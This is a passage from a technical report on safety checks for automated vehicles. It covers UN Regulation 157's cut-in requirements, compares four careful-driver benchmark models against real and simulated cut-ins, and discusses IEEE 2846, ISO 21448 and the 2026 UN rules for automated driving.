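NVIDIA's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* lists 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and two main processors in the company's robotaxi hardware. Those would be enough sensors to give the learned driver and the safety stack different ones. But NVIDIA's descriptions of Halos and the CLA do not specify whether the two stacks use separate sensor data, or which one prevails when they disagree.

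GM's *Compound AI* describes another learned driver with added constraints from physics and the rules of the road. Its planner and guardrails can use the same tracks and maps from the perception software. This makes the system easier to inspect, but a tracking error could cause errors in both the planner and the guardrails.

Mobileye combines its guardian with RSS, which it describes as a set of safety principles that a vehicle does not need to learn. Mobileye's failure calculation depends on how often the three parts fail together, but its public explanation of the guardian does not include a measured rate.

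Outsiders could judge these systems better if they knew how often a check intervenes. Pek and Althoff published figures for the Munich verifier, but Waymo and NVIDIA give none in their accounts of their safety layers.

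## UN Regulation 157, IEEE 2846 and the cut-in test

Companies publish little about how their safety layers work, so regulators have to judge a vehicle largely by how it drives. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is the most detailed official standard for cut-ins. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorways and similar roads until they ask the driver to take over. It took effect in January 2021, and the UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 57 parties. The regulation originally capped speed at 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h if the system can change lanes to reach a safe stopping place.

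### Which cut-ins the system must survive

The system must not cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". One clause turns this into numbers for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision if:

- the other vehicle is slower than the ego vehicle and keeps a constant speed;
- its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before its front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking; and
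- the time to collision (TTC) at that moment is long enough.

If v_rel is the difference in speed, in metres per second, the required TTC in seconds is:

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The formula describes a vehicle that takes 0.35 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle gains 0.35 × v_rel on the other car while reacting and v_rel²/(2 × 6) while braking to match its speed. Dividing the sum of these distances by v_rel gives the TTC threshold. If the ego vehicle is 10 m/s faster, the TTC must exceed 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres.

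Some dangerous cut-ins do not meet these conditions. A car 1.8 metres wide in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has to move 1.15 metres before its tyre is 0.3 metres over the marking. If it averages more than 1.6 m/s sideways, it covers that distance in under 0.72 seconds and the clause does not apply. The clause also does not cover a driver who brakes while moving over.

Another clause requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can. This requirement does not apply if that car has just cut in and left too short a gap, which is the weakness Koopman and colleagues pointed out in RSS. After such a cut-in, the system must restore its following distance (26.7 metres at 60 km/h for a car) without harsh braking, unless there is an emergency.

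In situations these clauses don't cover, the system must still try to minimise the risk, but the regulation does not require it to succeed every time. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that cut in, without specifying how early the system must react. Using a prediction to anticipate a cut-in adds caution, in the first section's terms.

### Four models of a careful driver

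The regulation suggests simulating a competent and careful human driver in the same situation to separate preventable collisions from unpreventable ones. The automated system should avoid any collision that the simulated driver avoids. Collisions that the simulated driver fails to avoid count as unpreventable, although under the regulation, automated systems are expected to avoid some of these as well.

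UN Regulation 157 offers two models for cut-ins: a human-driver model with fixed thresholds and the Fuzzy Safety Model (FSM). Researchers often compare them with two others, one based on the regulation's TTC clause and one based on RSS.

| Model | What triggers a reaction | Delay before braking | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC rule | TTC falls to the threshold in the clause | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² |
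| Competent and careful human driver | The other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane; the model brakes only if TTC is under 2 s | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 7.6 m/s², reached over 0.6 s |
| RSS | The longitudinal and lateral gaps are both below their safe values | Chosen by the designer | Chosen by the designer |
| FSM | The two cars' paths conflict and the gap ahead is too short | 0.75 s | Up to 4 m/s², or up to 6 m/s² if the danger is critical |

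The FSM is the most complicated of the four. It first checks whether the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the ego vehicle, and whether:

lateral gap / sideways speed < (longitudinal gap + both cars' lengths) / speed difference + 0.1 s

The left side is the time the other car needs to reach the ego vehicle's path, and the right side is roughly the time the ego vehicle needs to pass that car completely. The check therefore contains a simple prediction that both cars will keep their current speeds.

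The FSM then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score is based on whether the ego vehicle could stop in time if the other car braked at 7 m/s². It is 0 if comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, with two metres to spare, and 1 if even 6 m/s² would not be. The critical score assumes instead that the other car keeps its speed, and rises above 0 once comfortable braking would no longer prevent a collision. The model brakes at:

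- 4 × proactive score, if the critical score is 0; or
- 4 + 2 × critical score, if it is higher.

These graded scores make the model "fuzzy". In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) recommend fuzzy logic for setting such benchmarks and argue that regulations should set the performance a vehicle must achieve without dictating how it operates.

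### One cut-in, four results

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and a car in the next lane, with its rear 25 metres ahead, is doing 20 m/s. The car starts to move sideways into the ego vehicle's lane at a steady 1 m/s. The lanes and cars have the same dimensions as in the earlier motorway example, so the car reaches the lane marking after 0.85 seconds and the ego vehicle's path after 1.7 seconds. RSS uses that example's lateral values, with a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

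| Model | Reaction triggered | Braking begins | Smallest gap reached | Shortest starting gap without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC rule | 1.32 s | 1.67 s | 0 m | 23.3 m |
| Human driver | 0.38 s | 1.53 s | 0.3 m | 24.7 m |
| RSS | 0.29 s | 0.79 s | 8.8 m | 16.2 m |
| FSM | 0 s | 0.75 s | 3.4 m | 18.1 m |

All four avoid the collision, but the TTC rule barely does, because it starts braking at the last moment when 6 m/s² is still enough. The FSM starts braking first and never brakes harder than about 4 m/s². RSS starts at nearly the same time and brakes harder, so it keeps a larger gap. The calculation assumes that the TTC rule and RSS reach full braking instantly, which slightly overstates their performance.

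The RSS result depends on how researchers apply the model. In their version, the ego vehicle brakes once both distances are unsafe, although under the basic rules only the car cutting in would have to respond in this scenario.

If the car starts 24 metres ahead, the regulation's time-to-collision (TTC) clause requires the system to avoid the collision. But the regulation's human-driver model crashes in the same case, so by that model the collision is unpreventable.

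RSS and the FSM begin to brake while the other car is still in its own lane. If its driver were only weaving and steered back, both would have braked unnecessarily. The other two models would not have started braking, but because they brake later, they leave almost no margin when the cut-in is real.

### A car alongside

The FSM's check requires the rear of the other car to be ahead of the front of the ego vehicle. The model therefore never reacts to a car directly alongside, however quickly it moves over, and any resulting collision counts as unpreventable.

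In the earlier motorway example, braking at 6 m/s² was enough to avoid the drifting car if its front started two metres ahead of the ego vehicle's. Each car is 4.5 metres long, so they would overlap lengthwise by 2.5 metres. The FSM would not react there either, and would classify the collision as unpreventable even though braking could prevent it.

A slower adjacent vehicle doesn't help, because it falls further back and its rear never gets ahead of the ego vehicle's front. The TTC clause has the same problem, because it uses the distance from the ego vehicle's front to the other vehicle's rear, which isn't positive when the two overlap lengthwise.

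The regulation requires the system to detect cars alongside and, if necessary, adjust its speed or its position in the lane. The system must also respond to a collision risk from beside the vehicle. But the regulation sets no distance or reaction time for these duties. The minimum track tests include another vehicle driving close beside the ego vehicle, but do not require that other vehicle to swerve. An approval authority can add a test in which it does, but would have to decide for itself what counts as a pass.

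### How the models compare with real drivers

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the regulation's two models on 38 real near-crashes. The recordings came from a US study of more than 3,000 volunteers, whose cars carried cameras and radar. In each case, a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver braked in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking from the recording and let each model respond instead.

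| | Real drivers | Human-driver model | FSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical start of braking (median difference) | – | 0.5 s later than the driver | 0.7 s earlier than the driver |
| Began braking while the other car was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

With no reaction, 24 of the 38 cases would have ended in a collision, so the human-driver model failed in one-eighth of those. Its timing figures exclude four other cases in which it did not brake and no collision occurred.

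All three collisions involved a car moving sideways quickly. The model's delay is fixed at 1.15 seconds, so a faster car gets further into the lane before braking begins. In the example above, a car moving sideways at 1 m/s is 0.7 metres over the marking by then, and one moving at 2 m/s is 1.8 metres over, with its whole width in the ego vehicle's lane.

The FSM had the opposite problem of braking too readily. In five cases it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it braked for a car two lanes away. This sensitivity follows from its equations. At the speeds in the example, a car 60 metres ahead that drifts sideways at 0.3 m/s meets every condition for braking. If the drift lasts for the FSM's reaction time, the FSM starts to brake at up to 4 m/s², even though the car has moved only 23 centimetres, which is ordinary weaving.

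During approval, an automated vehicle can be excused for a crash that ordinary drivers avoid if the benchmark reacts too late, or blamed for a crash that no careful driver would have prevented if the benchmark reacts too early. Olleja and colleagues suspect that their drivers were, if anything, less careful than average, partly because many were young. If so, a competent and careful driver model should have reacted sooner than they did, and the late model's error is larger than the comparison shows. However, the sample was small and excluded drivers who steered away.

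de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, compared all four models on German motorway recordings from highD. They took 362 cut-ins by slower cars and simulated each at ten starting distances, from 2 seconds behind the other car down to 0.2 seconds. They also simulated 482 cases of a car ahead braking, again at ten distances.

| Model | Collisions in 3,620 cut-ins | Cut-ins in which TTC fell below 1 s | Collisions in 4,820 cases of a car ahead braking |
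|---|---|---|---|
| TTC rule | 349 (9.6%) | 2,249 | 2,202 |
| Human driver | 538 (14.9%) | 457 | 1,303 |
| RSS | 266 (7.3%) | 157 | 6 |
| FSM | 387 (10.7%) | 205 | 15 |

The recordings contained no collisions. Most of the simulated collisions presumably come from the very short starting distances, so the percentages are useful only for comparing the models. Some of the simulated collisions are side impacts, which explains why three models had more collisions than cases of TTC below one second.

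The methods differ most in the last column. A TTC threshold does not respond to braking by the car ahead until the gap is closing fast, whereas RSS and the FSM allow for hard braking in advance. The FSM did slightly worse than the TTC rule in cut-ins, perhaps because its reaction time is 0.4 seconds longer. The human-driver model that de Gelder and Op den Camp describe has a different delay from the one in the regulation, so its results may not exactly match those of the official version.

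The choice of model also changes which crashes count as preventable. Of the city crashes that Xiao and colleagues generated, a Japanese careful-driver model would have avoided 79.7%, fewer than the FSM or RSS would have. In 73.8% of the crashes all three models would have avoided the collision, and in 2.2% none would have. In the remaining 24%, whether the crash counts as one the automated vehicle should have prevented depends on which model the assessor picks.

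Safety measures can give different results even in simpler traffic. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compared 33 measures, including RSS, the FSM and the TTC clause, for a car following another in the same lane. The average agreement between pairs of measures was 0.65 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

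### Scenarios reduced to a few numbers

A recording of a cut-in contains the position of every vehicle many times a second. To generate thousands of test cases, engineers describe the manoeuvre with a few parameters. The regulation uses the starting distance, the forward speeds of both cars and the sideways speed of the car that cuts in. It assumes that this car's forward and sideways speeds stay constant until it has changed lanes.

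de Gelder and Op den Camp ran each recorded scenario and its simplified version through the models and checked whether both led to the same result. Adding the other car's average acceleration as a parameter made the results for cut-ins agree better. Assuming an instant lane change mostly made them much worse, because the ego vehicle had less time to react and the simplified version produced failures that the recording did not. Four or five parameters derived statistically from the recorded motion generally worked best. For a car ahead braking, the regulation's description missed many failures that occurred with the recorded motion.

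The example above shows how much one missing parameter can matter. If the other car holds a constant 20 m/s, it comes within 0.3 metres of the human-driver model but does not touch it. If the other car slows gently, at 1 m/s², while moving over, the model hits it at a closing speed of about 30 km/h. A test description that gives only constant speeds leaves out this deceleration.

The regulation's track tests reduce this problem because they must include cars that accelerate or brake as they cut in. de Gelder and Op den Camp recommend also requiring manufacturers to justify their choice of parameters. The best choice depends on the system under test, so regulators cannot choose one set of parameters for every vehicle.

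### When the automated car cuts in

The regulation also limits the ego vehicle's own lane changes. An approaching driver in the target lane must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap must never fall below the distance the ego vehicle travels in one second. The required distance is:

speed difference × reaction time + (speed difference)² / (2 × 3) + ego speed × 1 s

The reaction time is 1.4 seconds, or 0.4 seconds if the ego vehicle has been moving sideways for a second with the approaching vehicle in full view of its sensors. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 m/s and the approaching vehicle at 30 m/s, the 1.4-second reaction time gives a distance of 36 metres. RSS required 56 metres for the same speeds in the earlier example. The UN rule relies on the driver behind slowing down, whereas RSS also allows for the ego vehicle braking hard as soon as it has moved over.

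If the sensors detect no approaching vehicle, the system must assume that one is just out of range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, up to a maximum of 160 km/h. An ego vehicle travelling at 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit therefore needs sensors that reach at least 81 metres behind it. Like the phantom vehicles in Koschi's method, this assumption protects against road users that the sensors have missed.

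During a lane change, another vehicle may move into the same space from the far side of the target lane. The regulation handles this case with a prediction instead of an assumption. The system must use the other vehicle's indicators, its motion and the surrounding traffic to judge whether that vehicle might enter the target lane. If the system cannot see the indicators, it may start the lane change only if it judges that the vehicle will not get in the way, with an exception for following vehicles near merging and departing lanes. A wrong prediction can therefore permit a lane change that the ego vehicle should not have started.

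In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) compared lane changes by driver-assistance systems sold in the United States with UN limits. In autumn 2024, they drove six cars with such systems in live traffic on a motorway near Nashville. The systems steered through the lane change while a driver supervised, so the cars were not fully automated. UN Regulation 171, which does not apply in the United States, sets the distance for such systems using the formula above with a reaction time of 1.4 seconds.

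The researchers recorded 692 lane changes, some by human drivers and some by the systems. In 161 of them, another of their test cars was less than 100 metres behind in the target lane. Three of the cars had enough of these cases to study, and the systems in all three sometimes began a lane change with less than the UN distance behind them, as did the human drivers.

One system changed lanes so close in front of another car that the driver behind had to brake harder than 3 m/s². The FSM, applied from the following car's perspective, also classified this case as hard. The people in the cars considered it unsafe, and the team did not try to repeat it. Mattas and colleagues expect that similar lane changes happen to ordinary drivers, because each system behaved very consistently. They do not report why the system accepted the gap. It may have predicted that the other car would slow down, misestimated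 that car's speed or used a shorter minimum distance.

In other cases, the drivers behind often braked less than the FSM predicted, because people tend to accept a short gap for a while after a lane change. This makes traffic smoother, but a gap was not necessarily safe just because the driver behind the ego vehicle didn't brake.

### IEEE 2846 and ISO 21448

The UN models contain fixed values, such as 7 m/s² for the other car's hardest braking in the FSM, while RSS leaves such values open. IEEE 2846-2022, an industry standard, specifies which assumptions a safety model must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. The model must assume some limit on how hard a car ahead can brake and on how fast a car alongside can move sideways.

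IEEE 2846 does not set values for the limits used in a safety model, so two companies can follow it and still keep different distances. It makes the assumptions easier to compare, but a regulator or the company still has to decide how much caution is enough. Because the standard concerns these limits, it does not measure how often a predictor is right.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a computer crash. A predictor that outputs "keep lane" for a car about to change lanes may be working as designed, in which case the error falls under ISO 21448. Several of the recalls described earlier involved errors of this kind.

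ISO 21448 requires developers to look for weaknesses in the intended design and for the conditions that trigger them, such as an unusual vehicle or a driver who edges forward and stops. They must reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and provide evidence that unknown ones are rare enough. For a predictor, this could mean collecting the cut-ins it missed, finding what they have in common and testing whether the rest of the vehicle can handle them.

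The UN regulation includes the same idea in its audit of manufacturers. It requires that the system be free of unreasonable risk from faults and from design weaknesses, including false or missed detections. The auditors must know ISO 26262 and an earlier version of ISO 21448. They examine the manufacturer's analysis and check selected hazards. The audit can therefore cover a predictor's errors, but the outcome depends on which hazards the auditors select.

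### The 2026 rules and the predictor

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, numbered 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), and the other is a global technical regulation. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, the new regulation was expected to enter into force about a month later. That would be unusually quick, since Regulation 157 took seven months.

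The new rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks than Regulation 157 does. Manufacturers must have a system for managing safety and present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the technical regulation requires tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, then monitoring once the vehicles are in use. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) welcomed the rules but described them as the beginning of a framework that will need refinement rather than as proof that the technology works.

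This approach suits learned software, which can fail in situations that no fixed list of tests covers. It also gives manufacturers more influence over what counts as evidence. The published summaries mention no separate test of a motion predictor, but a safety case could include the predictor's error rates, and monitoring could reveal crashes that followed wrong forecasts.

Regulation 157 was also due for amendment at the June meeting, according to the Council of the EU, so some details of the 2023 version may have changed. The track tests in that version measure what the vehicle does and set no minimum accuracy for its forecasts. A vehicle with a poor predictor can pass the cut-in test if its distance checks and brakes are good enough. This is reasonable for missed cut-ins, because the vehicle's movement affects other road users whatever its software predicted.

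False alarms get less attention. One track test checks that the vehicle does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a harmless object such as a manhole cover. The minimum tests include no similar check for a car in the next lane that drifts towards the lane marking and then steers back. A system that brakes hard for every such drift could therefore pass all the listed cut-in tests, even though it would repeatedly endanger the cars behind it on a busy motorway.
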